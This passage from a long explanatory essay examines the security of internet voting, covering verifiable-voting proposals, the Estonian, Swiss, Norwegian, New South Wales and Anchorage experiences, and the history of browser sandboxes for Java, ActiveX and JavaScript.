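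If hackers on the server alter a published ballot, the proof fails or the voter notices. The weak point is the voter's device. The screen may show a vote for Smith while the app encrypts a vote for Jones, and the voter can't read the encrypted ballot to check.

An obvious remedy is for the app to show voters the random number it mixes into each ballot during encryption, but the number would then serve as a receipt for vote buyers. If the app didn't add this number, anyone could encrypt the name "Smith" and look for matches in the public list. A voter who knows the number can use it to encrypt "Smith" and confirm that the result matches the published ballot, but a vote buyer given the number can do the same. Researchers have known about this danger since a 1994 paper by Benaloh and Tuinstra, as Jonker, Mauw and Pang (2013) recount. Receipts would be especially dangerous online, where a program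 could check thousands of them and pay the sellers automatically.

The usual solution is cast-or-challenge checking, also called the Benaloh challenge. The app encrypts the ballot and displays a short code calculated from the encrypted version, which commits the app to that version. After the code appears, the voter chooses whether to cast the ballot or challenge it. If the voter casts it, the app never reveals the random number, so there is no receipt. If the voter challenges it, the app reveals the number, and the voter uses another device to check that the ballot contains the right name. The system then discards that ballot and the voter starts again. A malicious app can't alter only the ballots that will go unchecked, because it must display the code before the voter chooses.

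### The 2026 statement

In November 2025 the company Free & Fair released VoteSecure, an open-source set of cryptographic tools for end-to-end verifiable voting. The Mobile Voting Foundation, founded by the investor Bradley Tusk, paid for the work and announced that secure mobile voting was "within reach". The 21 computer scientists whose statement Princeton CITP published in January 2026 were replying to this campaign. Schneier, who signed the statement, hoped it would "hold back the tide for at least a while longer" (Schneier, 2026, *Internet Voting is Too Insecure for Use in Elections*).

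The signatories named three places where an attacker can change votes in any internet voting system: the voter's phone or computer, the central server, and the computers at the local election office that print ballots for scanning. They then gave five reasons why end-to-end verification does not solve the problem:

1. The checking app may be infected too, and may report that all is well.
2. Systems that give no receipts are complicated and confusing to use.
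3. The best known designs check only ballots that the voter then throws away, which most people find odd.
4. The checking app has to be separate from the voting app, and very few voters will go to the trouble of using it.
5. Voters who catch the system cheating can't prove it to officials.

Evidence for the fourth objection comes from polling stations where a machine prints each voter's choices on paper. Andrew Appel of Princeton, one of the signatories, notes in the CITP Blog post *Mobile Voting Project's vote-by-smartphone has real security gaps* that 93% of voters don't look at the paper carefully enough to notice a changed vote. Using a second device takes more effort than reading a piece of paper.

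Some of the signatories have written more favorably about verifiable voting elsewhere. Rivest and Poorvi Vora helped to write *Scantegrity Responds to Rice Study* (McBurnett, Carback and colleagues, 2014), which disputed a finding that Scantegrity II, one such system, was hard to use. Scantegrity II used paper ballots at polling stations, so officials had something physical to examine if a voter complained.

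### What checking can and cannot do

The signatories concluded that verification "doesn't add any useful security", but it can reveal tampering when many votes are targeted. If malicious software tries to change 100 votes, and each of those voters has a 5% chance of challenging the ballot, each attempt has a 95% chance of going unnoticed. The chance that all 100 go unnoticed is 0.95 to the power 100, or about 0.6%.

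Large attacks are even harder to hide. If only 1% of voters check their ballots, the chance that nobody notices an attack on 1,000 ballots is about one in 23,000. A low checking rate alone therefore does not make checking useless. If 5% of voters check, an attack on ten ballots would go unnoticed about 60% of the time, but ten votes rarely decide an election.

This calculation assumes that the checking device has not been compromised and that the attacker can't guess who will check. An attacker who knew that some voters never checked could target them. Rivest and Wack had warned that a system stops being software-independent in practice if people find the checks too difficult.

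Voters who detect the fraud also cannot prove it. In the example, about five of the 100 voters would discover the fraud and could vote again on another device. The other 95 would lose their votes without knowing it. Those five could show that the app encrypted a vote for Jones, but not that they had chosen Smith, because a voter who deliberately chose Jones could make the same complaint.

Voters who make honest mistakes will also complain. Suppose 100,000 people vote, 5,000 of them check, and one in every 1,000 checkers misremembers or taps the wrong name. An election with no attack would then produce five complaints, the same number as the attack on 100 ballots. An attack on 10,000 ballots would produce about 500 complaints, too many to blame on honest mistakes, but a few hundred supporters of a losing candidate could produce as many by lying. If officials cancelled elections because of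 such complaints, any organised group could force a rerun. The missing procedure, which experts call dispute resolution, would let officials tell true complaints from false ones. Appel points out that VoteSecure's own designers had classed dispute resolution as "Out of Scope".

The signatories' conclusion is therefore too strong if it means that checking achieves nothing. Checking protects the voters who do it. A surge of complaints would give officials a reason to examine phones for malware, or to have each party's observers run challenges on their own phones. The published proofs would also expose a server that altered ballots after publication, without relying on any voter's word. None of this would recover the votes that infected phones had changed. At best, officials would know that something had gone wrong and have to rerun the election, which is only the weak form of software independence.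 The fifth objection is by far the most serious when the loser must be convinced of the result.

### The developers' reply

Joseph Kiniry and Daniel Zimmerman of Free & Fair, who led the work on VoteSecure, are unusual targets for this criticism. Their paper *Hacking Internet Voting via Ballot Tampering* had shown how an attacker could alter ballots returned by email, and Zimmerman signed the 2020 letter against internet voting.

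VoteSecure's developers responded to early criticism by saying they shared many of the critics' goals but disagreed about "what is achievable—and meaningful—in unsupervised voting environments". The signatories took this as an admission that all the criticisms were accurate. It can also mean that the critics demand something no form of remote voting can provide. A bullying relative can watch someone fill in a postal ballot, and a voter can photograph one for a buyer before posting it, so anyone who accepts postal voting already accepts some risk of coercion and vote buying. This fairly answers the objection about coercion, but is a weaker answer on vote buying, which a program could carry out on a far larger scale. It does not answer the objection about malicious software, since nobody can rewrite postal ballots remotely.

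VoteSecure avoids some of the awkwardness of cast-or-challenge by letting voters check a ballot on a second device and then cast that same ballot. The signatories object that a voter who uses an ordinary computer as the second device could extract the random number from it and sell the vote. They also cite a "clash attack" that Vanessa Teague and Olivier Pereira found in January 2026. In such an attack, two people who voted the same way receive the same tracking code. Both find "their" ballot in the public list, so the attacker can replace one of the two votes.

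Kiniry and Zimmerman claim less for VoteSecure than its sponsor does. In *An open engine for checking ballots*, they compare it to a car engine because another company must still build the rest of the system, including the voting app, identity checks and a procedure for handling failed checks. They say it can provide software independence only if that company builds the rest correctly and voters and auditors carry out the checks. They have corrected three flaws that outside researchers found. No public election has used any version of VoteSecure.

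Tusk made a broader defence in a radio interview, which Appel quotes. Tusk said that each city or state would want its own procedure for disputes and could have a supplier build it. Appel replied that nobody knows a procedure that works. Tusk agreed that malicious software was a real risk but said that polling stations and the post also fail, and that critics were holding mobile voting to an "absolute standard of perfection". But a lost crate of postal ballots affects a limited number of voters, and officials can usually detect and measure the loss.

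Researchers are still working on the conflict between secrecy and proof. *Secrecy and Verifiability* (2026), an introduction to the field, argues that a system can offer a balance of both. Several designs try to protect voters from coercion. *TRIP* (Merino, Colombo and colleagues, 2025), for example, lets voters create fake voting credentials to hand to a coercer. Other results are less encouraging. *On the Necessity of Pre-agreed Secrets for Thwarting Last-minute Coercion* (Qiao, Arapinis and Zacharias, 2026) found vulnerabilities in a protocol published two years earlier. *Revisiting Silent Coercion* (Chaum, Carback and Clark, 2026) argues that if someone secretly obtains a voter's credential, the voter can no longer be sure of casting the intended vote, because the system can't tell the two people apart. This research gives some reason not to call internet voting impossible in principle,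 but protecting voters from coercion does not protect them from malware on their phones.

### Voters for whom paper works badly

The best case for internet voting is that it would help people who cannot easily vote any other way. For soldiers and civilians abroad, a paper ballot may have to travel overseas and back before a deadline. Route Fifty reported an official finding that 20% to 29% of eligible overseas voters in 2000 could not get a ballot or got it too late. Such figures need caution. Government Executive found that a similar claim, that a third of overseas voters could not take part, came from a misreading of a limited survey of military personnel who had not voted.

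Paper ballots also fail many disabled people. Rivest and Wack acknowledged that a blind voter may be unable to check a printed ballot without help, and may have to rely on software to read it aloud. A system that is software-independent for most voters may therefore not be software-independent for blind voters. People who can't mark a postal ballot themselves must tell a helper how they want to vote, so their vote is no longer secret.

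There are partial remedies. Election offices can send blank ballots over the internet for voters to print and post, which removes half the postal delay but does little for voters who can't handle paper. The critics of SERVE suggested that overseas voters use supervised voting kiosks instead of their own computers, and NIST (2011) agreed that kiosks would reduce many of the threats, including coercion and vote selling. But kiosks would not help voters who can't leave home.

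Many American states already let some military and overseas voters return ballots by email, fax or a website. Kiniry and Zimmerman can reasonably argue that a verifiable system should be compared with those methods as well as with a polling station. A well-built system based on VoteSecure would probably be safer than email, which offers no comparable check. But Tusk promotes phone voting for the general public, which would expose far more ballots to a single attack.

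Even a small programme can matter in a close election. Six Florida counties had signed up for SERVE. George W. Bush had won the state, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes in 2000.

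## Internet voting: the places that went ahead

In October 2005, less than two years after the Pentagon cancelled SERVE, Estonia became the first country to offer internet voting in a nationwide election with binding results. Only 9,317 people used it, fewer than 2% of those who voted (Jēkabsons, 2026). The online share reached 44% in the 2019 parliamentary election (IDC Online, *I-voting triunfa en Estonia*, 2019) and passed half in 2023. In the latest local elections, in October 2025, it was about 46%, or 270,818 of 594,117 votes (State Electoral Office, *Local elections 2025*, 2025).

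No other country relies on internet voting to this extent. Switzerland, Norway, the Australian state of New South Wales and many American states have offered it to smaller groups, and some of these places have stopped.

### How Estonians vote online

Estonians carry a national identity card with a chip that holds two secret keys, each protected by its own PIN. One key proves who the holder is, and the other makes digital signatures, which are as legally binding as handwritten ones. People use the cards for banking and government business, so election officials did not have to invent a way to identify voters online.

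The procedure imitates the two envelopes of a postal vote, in which a plain inner envelope hides the ballot and an outer one carries the voter's name. The State Electoral Office's *Introduction to i-voting* describes roughly these steps:

1. The voter downloads the voting app to a computer and uses the identity card, or an equivalent on a phone, to log in.
2. The voter picks a candidate. The app encrypts the choice with the election's public key, which makes the inner envelope.
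3. The voter signs the encrypted ballot with the second PIN, which adds the outer envelope.
4. The app sends the ballot to a collecting server. A separate service gives it a time stamp, so that auditors can check later that the collecting server has not lost any.
5. On the evening of election day, officials discard votes that the voter has since replaced, remove the signatures and decrypt the anonymous ballots. Members of the National Electoral Committee share control of the key.
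6. Usually on the next day, an auditor checks the count with the help of a mathematical shuffle.

Estonia lets online voters vote again because nobody can stop a husband from watching his wife vote at home. Online voting runs from Monday morning to Saturday evening of election week, and only the last online vote counts. A paper vote cancels any online vote, and since 2021 online voters have been able to cast a paper vote on election day, after online voting has closed. The Supreme Court accepted repeat voting in 2005 and, as Jēkabsons explains, considered it an essential safeguard for a free and secret vote. Repeat voting gives less protection against someone who keeps the victim's card and PINs, or who watches the victim until the polls close.

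Since 2013 voters have also been able to check their ballots with a phone. After the vote, the computer displays a QR code containing the random number that the voting app used to encrypt the ballot. The phone fetches the encrypted ballot from the server, encrypts each candidate's number with the same random number until one result matches, and shows that candidate's name. This gives voters a receipt showing how they voted, which designers of verifiable systems try to avoid. Estonia limits the check to half an hour and relies on repeat voting to make the receipt useless to vote buyers, who can't tell whether the person will vote again later.

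### The 2014 study

In 2013 a team of researchers observed Estonia's local elections in person. One member, J. Alex Halderman, had also worked on the attack on the Washington, DC, system. The team interviewed staff, read the published code and watched the official videos of the preparations, some of which showed passwords. They saw officials download software over an unprotected connection and use a personal memory stick to move the results.

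The researchers also built a copy of the system in a laboratory and attacked it. Malicious software on a voter's computer could record the PIN, wait until the voter next inserted the identity card, and then cast a replacement vote. Malicious software on the counting server could change the result. *E-voting in Estonia* (2016) sorts the team's criticisms into four groups: inadequate procedures, lax day-to-day security, too little transparency and flaws in the published code. The team thought that a hostile state, a skilled criminal or a dishonest insider could attack the system successfully. It recommended that Estonia "discontinue the I-voting system", as quoted in *A Trustworthy Electronic Voting System for Australian Federal Elections* (2018).

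The electoral committee refused, replying that the designers had already accounted for these kinds of attack, that nobody could feasibly use them to change a real result, and that the system had stood up to a decade of reviews. *Estonian Voting Verification Mechanism Revisited* (2016) says the designers had long maintained that online voting was as secure as an ordinary election.

The careless handling of passwords and memory sticks happened in a real election, so the committee could not dismiss it as theoretical. The vote-changing attacks were demonstrated only on a copy of the system. They showed that a capable attacker who got malicious software onto the right machines could alter votes, but not how hard it would be to get the software there unnoticed.

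### Findings since then

Estonia replaced much of the system in 2017. *UC Modelling and Security Analysis of the Estonian IVXV Internet Voting System* (2021) points out that until then, only physical and organisational measures had protected the servers. The new version added the time-stamping service and the mathematical shuffle, so auditors no longer had to trust that the servers had done their work correctly.

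The new version's first election took place during a crisis over the identity cards. At the end of August 2017, researchers warned Estonia that the chips in about 750,000 cards had generated weak keys. An attacker could work out a card's secret key from its public one and then sign votes as its owner. The government let the October election go ahead and suspended the affected keys only in November. It had a case for waiting, because the researchers estimated that renting enough computing power to break a single key could cost tens of thousands of dollars, so stealing thousands of votes would have been very expensive. But the whole country depended on the flawed component, and a cheaper attack would have made the flaw a class break.

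In 2021 the cryptographer Olivier Pereira showed that malware could defeat the phone check by exploiting repeat voting, which is meant to protect voters from coercion. A malicious voting app casts the vote the voter wants, then pretends to crash before displaying the barcode. The voter starts again and signs a second time. The app uses that signature to vote for somebody else, but displays the barcode for the first vote. The phone shows the right name, although the second vote has already replaced the first. The attack needs no access to the phone or the servers.

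### Two decades without a known theft

No one is known to have stolen a vote in an Estonian online election. How strongly this suggests that the elections were secure depends on how likely anyone was to notice a theft, which has changed over time.

Before 2013, voters could not check that the server had received the vote they intended. In 2011, a student wrote demonstration malware that could interfere with online votes without the voter's knowledge, and he asked the Supreme Court to annul the election result, but the court refused. We can learn almost nothing from elections in that period about the effect of infected computers, because nobody could have seen any damage.

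The evidence has been better since 2013. The 2021 study of the redesigned system found that only about 4% of online voters checked their ballots, but concluded that this was enough to make the system verifiable in practice. *I-voting* (2025), published by Estonia's information system authority (RIA), reports a record of nearly 10% at the 2024 European election. If each voter has a 10% chance of checking, the chance that 50 altered ballots all escape notice is about 0.5%. An Estonian who catches a false vote can also replace it, online or on paper, without proving anything to an official. Large-scale, indiscriminate vote theft through voters' computers has therefore probably not happened in recent elections. This conclusion is weaker if an attacker used Pereira's method, also infected voters' phones, or picked victims who never check.

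RIA also detected no attacks on the election systems in 2024, although some web browsers briefly flagged the official voting app as malware. Detecting no attacks is weaker evidence than the voters' checks, because a skilled intruder would try to avoid detection.

The record provides the least evidence about secrecy. Until officials remove the signatures, the server holds encrypted ballots with names attached. Anyone who obtained those ballots and the decryption key could see how each person voted without any voter noticing. Malware on a voter's computer could also record the vote as it was cast.

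A long record would also be stronger evidence if capable attackers had tried to break the system. When a reader on Princeton CITP's site asked about Estonia, one signatory of the 2026 statement against internet voting conceded that the country has long experience of withstanding Russian cyberattacks, but added that Russia had been distracted by another neighbour for a decade. The signatory also said that voters' devices remained vulnerable and that the system depends on an honest government and on identity cards without hidden weaknesses.

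Most Estonian parties accept the system, and foreign observers have often praised it. The Council of Europe's *Local Elections in Estonia* (2025) called the 2025 elections well organised and transparent, "including via internet voting". Losing parties are harder to persuade, as the 2023 election showed. The nationalist party EKRE led while officials were counting paper votes, but fell well behind when they added the online votes. EKRE disputed the result, and the Supreme Court rejected its complaints. The swing is not evidence of fraud, because online and paper voters had different preferences. But EKRE's supporters could not recount the online votes by hand, and had to rely on proofs that few people can follow.

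### Switzerland's flawed proof

Swiss cantons, which run elections, have held more than 300 trials of internet voting since 2004, according to the Federal Chancellery's *E-Voting*. Voters receive a printed sheet by post, with a different secret code for each possible answer on the ballot. After they vote, the server returns the code for the answer it received, and they compare it with the sheet. Malicious software on a phone can change a yes to a no, but it has no access to the code the voter expects to see for yes. Voters need neither a national identity card nor a second device, but the printers must keep the codes secret.

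In February 2019 Swiss Post published the source code of a new version of its internet voting system and invited the public to attack it. More than 3,000 people registered for the test, and none got into the electronic ballot box. People who read the code found the serious flaws. In March, Sarah Jamie Lewis, Olivier Pereira and Vanessa Teague announced that the proof that votes had been shuffled honestly, on which the system's verification depended, could be forged.

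To make such a proof, a server first commits to its shuffle, like someone sealing a prediction in an envelope. It must then answer a random question, which it can do only if it hasn't added or changed a ballot. The commitment is binding only if nobody knows a hidden relationship between certain starting numbers, and the Swiss software gave outsiders no way to confirm that those numbers were random. Whoever ran the server could have chosen numbers whose relationship they knew. They could then have replaced votes, changed what the server had committed to after seeing the question, and published a proof that passed every test.

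The government pointed out that the flaw did not let an outsider break in. But whoever ran the server could have used it to cheat, and universal verification exists so that people need not trust the server's operator. The researchers soon found more flaws, one of which affected the older version that four cantons were already using. Swiss Post withdrew that version before the May vote, and in June the government gave up its plan to make internet voting a regular channel, according to the timeline in the Federal Chancellery's *Media releases*.

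Trials resumed in June 2023 under new rules. The source code must be public, outside experts examine the system for the government, and Swiss Post pays people who find flaws. In their first reports, in 2022, the experts found the system much improved but still in need of substantial work. A canton may offer online voting to at most 30% of its resident voters, and all the cantons together to at most 10% of the national electorate. Swiss citizens abroad do not count towards these limits.

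### Basel's lost password

On 8 March 2026 the canton of Basel-Stadt failed to count 2,048 votes because it could not open its electronic ballot box. About 10,300 Swiss citizens abroad and 30 disabled residents were entitled to vote online there, according to Swissinfo (2026).

Decryption requires two 50-character passwords, too long for anyone to memorise both. The canton's administrators hold one and an electoral commission holds the other, so neither group can decrypt the votes alone. Canton of Neuchâtel's *Incident à Bâle-Ville* (2026) explains that each password is stored on three memory sticks protected by a PIN. A stick permanently erases its contents after ten wrong PINs. Basel's officials entered the correct PIN on all three of the administrators' sticks, but none worked.

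Prosecutors opened a criminal investigation after police specialists found grounds for an initial suspicion of electoral fraud (Swissinfo's *Basel e-voting glitch leaves 2,000 votes uncounted* (2026)). Reversemode's *A Swiss E-Voting Mystery* (2026), written by the top-ranked researcher in Swiss Post's reward programme, doubts that three such sticks could fail together by chance and considers it more likely that someone with physical access entered wrong PINs on purpose. This explanation is an inference from how the sticks work, and in June the cantons were still waiting for the results of an outside inquiry.

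Officials stressed that Swiss Post's system had worked and that only the canton's memory sticks had failed. The political scientist Michael Hermann rejected the distinction, telling Swissinfo that "any human error is also related to the system". He has a point, because voters depend on the whole procedure, including the safe and the memory sticks. According to its own report, the security company Orange Cyberdefense Switzerland had been checking the participating cantons' procedures, including Basel's, for the government.

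The five other cantons that use or planned to use the system reviewed their procedures and concluded that these work if people follow them. They now keep an extra copy of the administrators' password on an encrypted computer that is never connected to the internet. The extra copy makes the password harder to lose but easier to steal. It protects better against a faulty stick than against sabotage, because the same administrators are responsible for the safe that holds the computer.

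Basel suspended its trial until the end of 2026. It had planned to offer online voting to up to 30% of its voters from the second half of the year (Canton of Basel-Stadt's *Regierungsratsbeschluss vom 12. August 2025* (2025)). The programme grew elsewhere. In September the government approved online voting for 32,366 residents of Neuchâtel and 7,200 of its citizens abroad (Blick's *Le vote électronique revient à Neuchâtel* (2026)). Inside IT's *Kantone weiten Tests von E-Voting aus* (2026) reported on 30 November that the other five cantons all want to expand online voting further.

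### Why Norway and New South Wales stopped

Norway held trials in 2011 and 2013. In the second, about 70,000 people in twelve municipalities voted online. Voters received a code by text message to compare with a printed card. A programming error in 2013 weakened the encryption of thousands of ballots, but no attack came to light. The government ended the trials in 2014, citing disagreement between the parties and voters' fears that their choices might become public. Research had also found no clear gain in turnout.

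New South Wales kept using internet voting for years after researchers found a serious flaw in its iVote system. In the 2015 state election, iVote received 280,000 ballots, then the largest number of internet votes anywhere. While voting was under way, Halderman and Teague (2015), in *The New South Wales iVote System*, showed that the voting page loaded a traffic-measuring program from an outside server with poor security. An attacker who could intercept a voter's connection to that server could replace the program and then read or change the vote. Officials fixed the flaw after the researchers reported it, but the system had already run this way for five days. At least one seat was decided by far fewer votes than iVote received in those five days.

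Nobody showed that an attacker had used the flaw, but the possibility remained, and the state kept iVote. In 2019 officials acknowledged that iVote, which came from the same supplier as the Swiss system, had the same flaw in its proof that the votes had been shuffled honestly. They said they would fix it and that the computer involved was not connected to any other, and they used iVote in that year's election.

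An outage in the local elections of December 2021 finally ended iVote. Too many people tried to use it at once, and some who had registered could not vote. The electoral commission compared the number of people shut out with the winning margins and found three contests in which their votes could have changed the result. It took these contests to the state's Supreme Court, which voided them in March 2022, and they had to be run again. The commission did not offer iVote at the 2023 state election.

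The outage did less harm than an undetected theft of the same number of votes would have done, but it left a list of people who had tried and failed to vote, so a court could measure the damage and order a remedy. The flaw of 2015 had exposed many more votes but left nothing to count, so the results stood. iVote's closure over an outage is therefore poor evidence that outages are the greater danger, since they are the failures that officials can see.

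### Anchorage

In 2020 four US federal agencies, including the FBI and CISA, advised the states that returning ballots electronically was high-risk even with safeguards, but left the choice to them.

Anchorage, Alaska, has accepted ballots by email and fax since 2018. In 2025 it added a web portal run by the company Democracy Live, and any registered voter may apply to use it. Officials check the applicant's details and signature, then email a link. The voter marks a ballot on screen, and the election office prints it for counting, according to the Municipality of Anchorage's *Voting by Secure Document Portal*. Of 60,455 votes that year, 136 came through the portal.

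A newspaper article in November 2025 presented Anchorage as a test of voting by phone, and Bradley Tusk's Mobile Voting Project said the city was the first to adopt it. The city sent the project a cease-and-desist letter. Bodon and Biondini (2026) report in *Anchorage election officials push back on 'misleading' claims* that Democracy Live had not started using the project's VoteSecure software, and that about 2,500 other American jurisdictions offer similar ways to return a ballot.

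Anchorage mailed 201,524 ballot packages and sent 287 electronic ones for its April 2026 election, according to the municipality's *Certification of the April 7, 2026, Regular Municipal Election* (2026). Electronic returns made up 0.36% of the envelopes received. An attack on so few ballots could change the outcome of only a very close race.

But each electronic ballot has less protection than an Estonian one. Michael Specter and Halderman examined Democracy Live's system in 2020 and found that malicious software on the voter's device, or anyone who controlled the company's servers, could change votes undetected. The office prints a paper ballot only after the electronic one arrives, so the voter never sees it, although the city says that a "voter-verified paper ballot" is available for recounts.

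### What they changed in order to proceed

Estonia's identity cards let officials be fairly sure whose card signed a vote, whereas many American proposals have no reliable way to identify the voter. Officials still can't be sure that the card signed the same vote its owner saw on the screen. The 2017 fault also showed that a national identity system can fail for hundreds of thousands of people at once.

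The Swiss limits reduce the effect of any attack or mistake that isn't prevented. In Basel the margins were wide enough that 2,048 missing votes did not change the results. But a limit protects an election only if the margin is wide, and each expansion of the trials weakens that protection.

Paper ballots help most when people discover a problem before the polls close. Estonians who distrust their computer can cancel their online vote by voting on paper at a polling station. Basel learned of its problem three days before the count, but Christine D'Souza, a former local politician living in France, told Swissinfo that the canton had warned her too late to vote another way. The votes already in the electronic ballot box had no paper copies that could be counted instead.

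None of these measures removes the danger from infected devices, so each government had to decide that the remaining risk was acceptable. The benefits vary. A Council of Europe report on Estonia's 2007 election found that roughly a tenth of online voters would probably or certainly not have voted without the online option, but online voters were then only 5.4% of the total, so the effect on turnout was negligible. The benefit is much greater for disabled and overseas voters who have trouble voting on paper.

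Latvia, Estonia's neighbor, treats local referendums differently from elections. Its law has provided for electronic early voting in local referendums since August 2025. In January 2026, when an interviewer asked the head of its election commission about internet voting in elections, he answered "no".

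## Running strangers' code in the web browser

In the mid-1990s, browser makers decided that a web page could contain a program as well as text and pictures. Nobody could refuse this on behalf of the whole web, the way an election commission can refuse to offer internet voting. Netscape, whose browser most people used, added support for Java applets and JavaScript in early 1996, and Microsoft added a third method, ActiveX, that summer. From then on, people who followed a link might run a stranger's program without knowing it.

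An ordinary program can do whatever its user can do, including reading the user's files, deleting them or sending them to someone else. People already took this risk when they installed software, but they did that rarely. Hopwood (1997), in *A Comparison between Java and ActiveX Security*, observed that people visit web pages far more often and expect to read a stranger's page safely. Sun Microsystems, which created the programming language Java, knew about the danger. Its description of its browser, *HotJava(tm)*, called importing and running code from the network "an open invitation to security problems".

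### Java applets

An applet was a small Java program that the browser downloaded with a page and ran immediately. Sun meant applets to run in a sandbox, a restricted environment where they could not reach the user's files or freely contact other computers. The sandbox relied on the rules of the Java language. Unlike a C program, which can try to read any location in its memory, a Java program can use only the objects it has been given, and only in the ways their types allow. The browser checked every applet against these rules, and a component called the security manager decided whether to allow risky requests, such as opening a file.

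*Java Security*, by Dean, Felten and Wallach (1996), examined how well this worked in Sun's and Netscape's browsers. Felten and Wallach later helped to defeat the music industry's watermarks. The paper reported a flaw in how browsers enforced the rule that an applet could contact only the server it came from. The browser looked up the numerical addresses of the applet's home server and of the computer it wanted to contact, and allowed the connection if any address appeared in both lists. But an attacker can run the directory that supplies addresses for the attacker's own domain, and could list both the attacker's server and a machine inside the victim's company under one name. The lists would then overlap, and the applet could attack the company's machine from behind its firewall, the barrier meant to keep outsiders away. The CERT Coordination Center (1996), an American centre that issues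 security warnings, explained that the browser should instead remember the numerical address the applet actually came from and allow connections only to that address.

Another flaw was worse because it broke the type rules. An applet could create its own class loader, the component that decides which piece of code a name refers to, and make the same name refer to different code in two parts of a program. One part would create an object with a private field, and the other would treat that field as public. An applet that did this could change nearly any variable in the system, including the ones the security manager used to decide which code to trust. In March 1996 the CERT Coordination Center warned that a weakness in the process that checked applets let a hostile applet do anything the user could do. CERT had received no reports of anyone exploiting the weakness.

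Dean and colleagues concluded that the Java system "in its current form cannot easily be made secure". They called for significant redesign of the language, the format in which browsers received applets, and the software that ran them. Java had no precise security policy and no formal description of its type rules, so nobody could prove that the sandbox worked. As a precedent, they cited an attempt in the early 1970s to build a safe version of Fortran, which failed completely because its designers overlooked the consequences of one instruction.

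The researchers' verdict covered one design, and they predicted that people would keep finding flaws in it. They suspected that rival systems would look just as bad under the same scrutiny, but they thought the remedy was "more work", and they proposed some of it themselves. They did not claim that systems for running strangers' code cannot be secured.

### The advice to switch it off

CERT told people to disable Java until they had installed the repaired version of Netscape's browser. Even then, it advised them to turn off both Java and JavaScript unless they needed them. It also noted that Netscape's home page would not display without JavaScript.

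NASA's incident response team, NASIRC, went further in *JAVA Class Loader Hole Recently Discovered* (1996), repeating its recommendation to use every browser with Java and JavaScript switched off. Staff could turn them on after reaching a site they trusted, but should turn them off again before leaving. This amounted to advice not to run strangers' code at all, but it concerned the browsers of June 1996, not future ones.

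The Princeton researchers gave the public milder advice. *Java Security* (1996), by the Princeton Secure Internet Programming Team, told people to disable Java and JavaScript if they kept data that an unscrupulous adversary might want. It accepted that others would be content to live with the risk, since nobody had publicly confirmed a break-in through Java. The team answered "No" when asked whether the problem would ever go away, explaining that companies were rushing out new features and would keep making mistakes. Three years later, McGraw and Felten's *Securing Java* still said that the safest course was to disable Java before visiting unknown sites.

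### ActiveX: a signature and the user's consent

Microsoft's ActiveX had no sandbox. Developers digitally signed their ActiveX programs, called controls. The browser checked the signature, showed the user the publisher's name and asked whether to run the control. If the user agreed, the control could do anything on the computer that the user could. In the slides for *Trust Management and Internet Client Security*, Microsoft's Blair Dillaway compared a signed control to shrink-wrapped software from a shop and listed "No restrictions on functionality" among the design's features.

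A signature shows who vouched for a program and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the program is harmless. In *How Does Java Security Stack Up?*, from *Securing Java*, McGraw and Felten pointed out that users had to trust a control completely or not at all. A single mistake could expose them to later attacks, because a hostile control could change the security settings. McGraw and Felten doubted that users would choose well. Felten liked to say that users offered a choice between security and dancing pigs would "pick dancing pigs every time".

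Microsoft replied that signing made internet software as safe or unsafe as boxed software. Signing was also supposed to make authors accountable for any harm. But Felten noted, according to Tech Monitor, that a control that wiped the disk would also erase the evidence of who did it, and that the harmful program might have arrived days before the damage.

Even an honest author could endanger users. Hopwood studied a signed control called IntraApp, which a small company had written for use inside office networks. It displayed icons and ran the matching program when the user clicked a button. The web page set the location of the control's list of programs, so an attacker could build a page that pointed to a different list, in which a harmless-looking icon started the attacker's program. The control was working as its author intended, so there was no bug to fix.

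Hopwood asked whether ActiveX or Java would be secure if programmers fixed every bug, and answered "a definite no" for both. Java's remaining problems mostly concerned signed applets, which could request extra privileges, and Hopwood thought that authenticating the whole web page would solve many of them. Hopwood suggested that it might be more practical to abandon ActiveX on the internet and keep it for internal networks, which was the closest any of these warnings came to a claim that a design could not be fixed.

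Felten's slides, also titled *Java Security*, summarised the difference: hostile code might break Java's sandbox, while an ActiveX user might trust too many programs. A company can repair a sandbox and send everyone the new version, but it has no comparable way to improve users' judgement.

### JavaScript and the same-origin rule

JavaScript, which is unrelated to Java despite its name, began as a simple language for making pages respond to clicks and typing. Netscape gave it no command for opening a user's files and no way to connect freely to other computers, so scripts could in theory do little harm to the computer. But they could still harm a user who had pages from several websites open at once.

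The same-origin rule keeps those websites apart. An origin is the combination of a protocol (such as https), a host name and a port number, which identifies a service on the host. A script may read a page only if the page has the same origin as the script's own page. For example, if a person has a bank's website open in one tab and a game in another, the game's script can't read the account balance because the two pages have different host names.

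The rule had gaps from the start. It stops a script from reading another site's pages but not from sending requests to that site, so a hostile page could sometimes make a visitor's browser submit a payment form to a bank. The rule also gives no protection if an attacker gets a script into the bank's own page, because the browser then treats it as the bank's script. In 2005 a programmer, Samy Kamkar, hid a script in his profile on the social network MySpace. The script copied itself to the profile of everyone who viewed an infected profile, and reached over a million profiles in less than a day.

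Netscape's programmers also made mistakes in enforcing JavaScript's limits. *Securing Java* lists early attacks, found by the researcher John LoVerso, in which scripts tracked every site a person visited and stole files. JavaScript's early record therefore gave little reason to expect it to outlast the other two.

### How ActiveX and applets ended

In the early 2000s, websites repeatedly prompted visitors to install ActiveX controls, many of which contained spyware. Microsoft made these prompts less prominent in 2004. Attackers also exploited mistakes in legitimate controls, as Hopwood had predicted, and Microsoft repeatedly released updates to block particular controls. Its Edge browser, released in 2015, did not support ActiveX. Microsoft retired Internet Explorer on most computers in 2022 but kept a compatibility mode in Edge for businesses with old internal websites, which is roughly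 the use Hopwood had suggested for ActiveX in 1997.

Java applets took longer to become a serious danger to the public, but by about 2010 criminals were using flaws in the Java sandbox to infect computers on a large scale. In 2012 the Flashback malware infected about 600,000 Macs, partly through a flaw that Oracle, Java's new owner, had fixed but Apple had not yet fixed in its own version. In January 2013 the US Department of Homeland Security advised people to disable Java in their browsers unless they really needed it, even after installing the latest fix. CERT had given nearly the same advice in 1996. Chrome dropped support for the Java plug-in in 2015 and Firefox in 2017, and Oracle removed the plug-in from new versions of Java in 2018.

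JavaScript replaced Java applets only partly because of security. Applets started slowly, iPhones never ran them, and JavaScript needed no plug-in. Building JavaScript into the browser also helped with security, because browser updates repaired the JavaScript software too, whereas many people left old versions of Java on their computers for years. Almost every website now uses JavaScript, and scripts can do far more than in 1996. They can use the camera, the microphone and the user's location if the user gives that site permission.

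### Process sandboxes and site isolation

Programs that run JavaScript have had, and still have, flaws as serious as those in the Java sandbox. Since 2008, browser makers have responded mainly by adding barriers that work even after an attacker exploits such a flaw.

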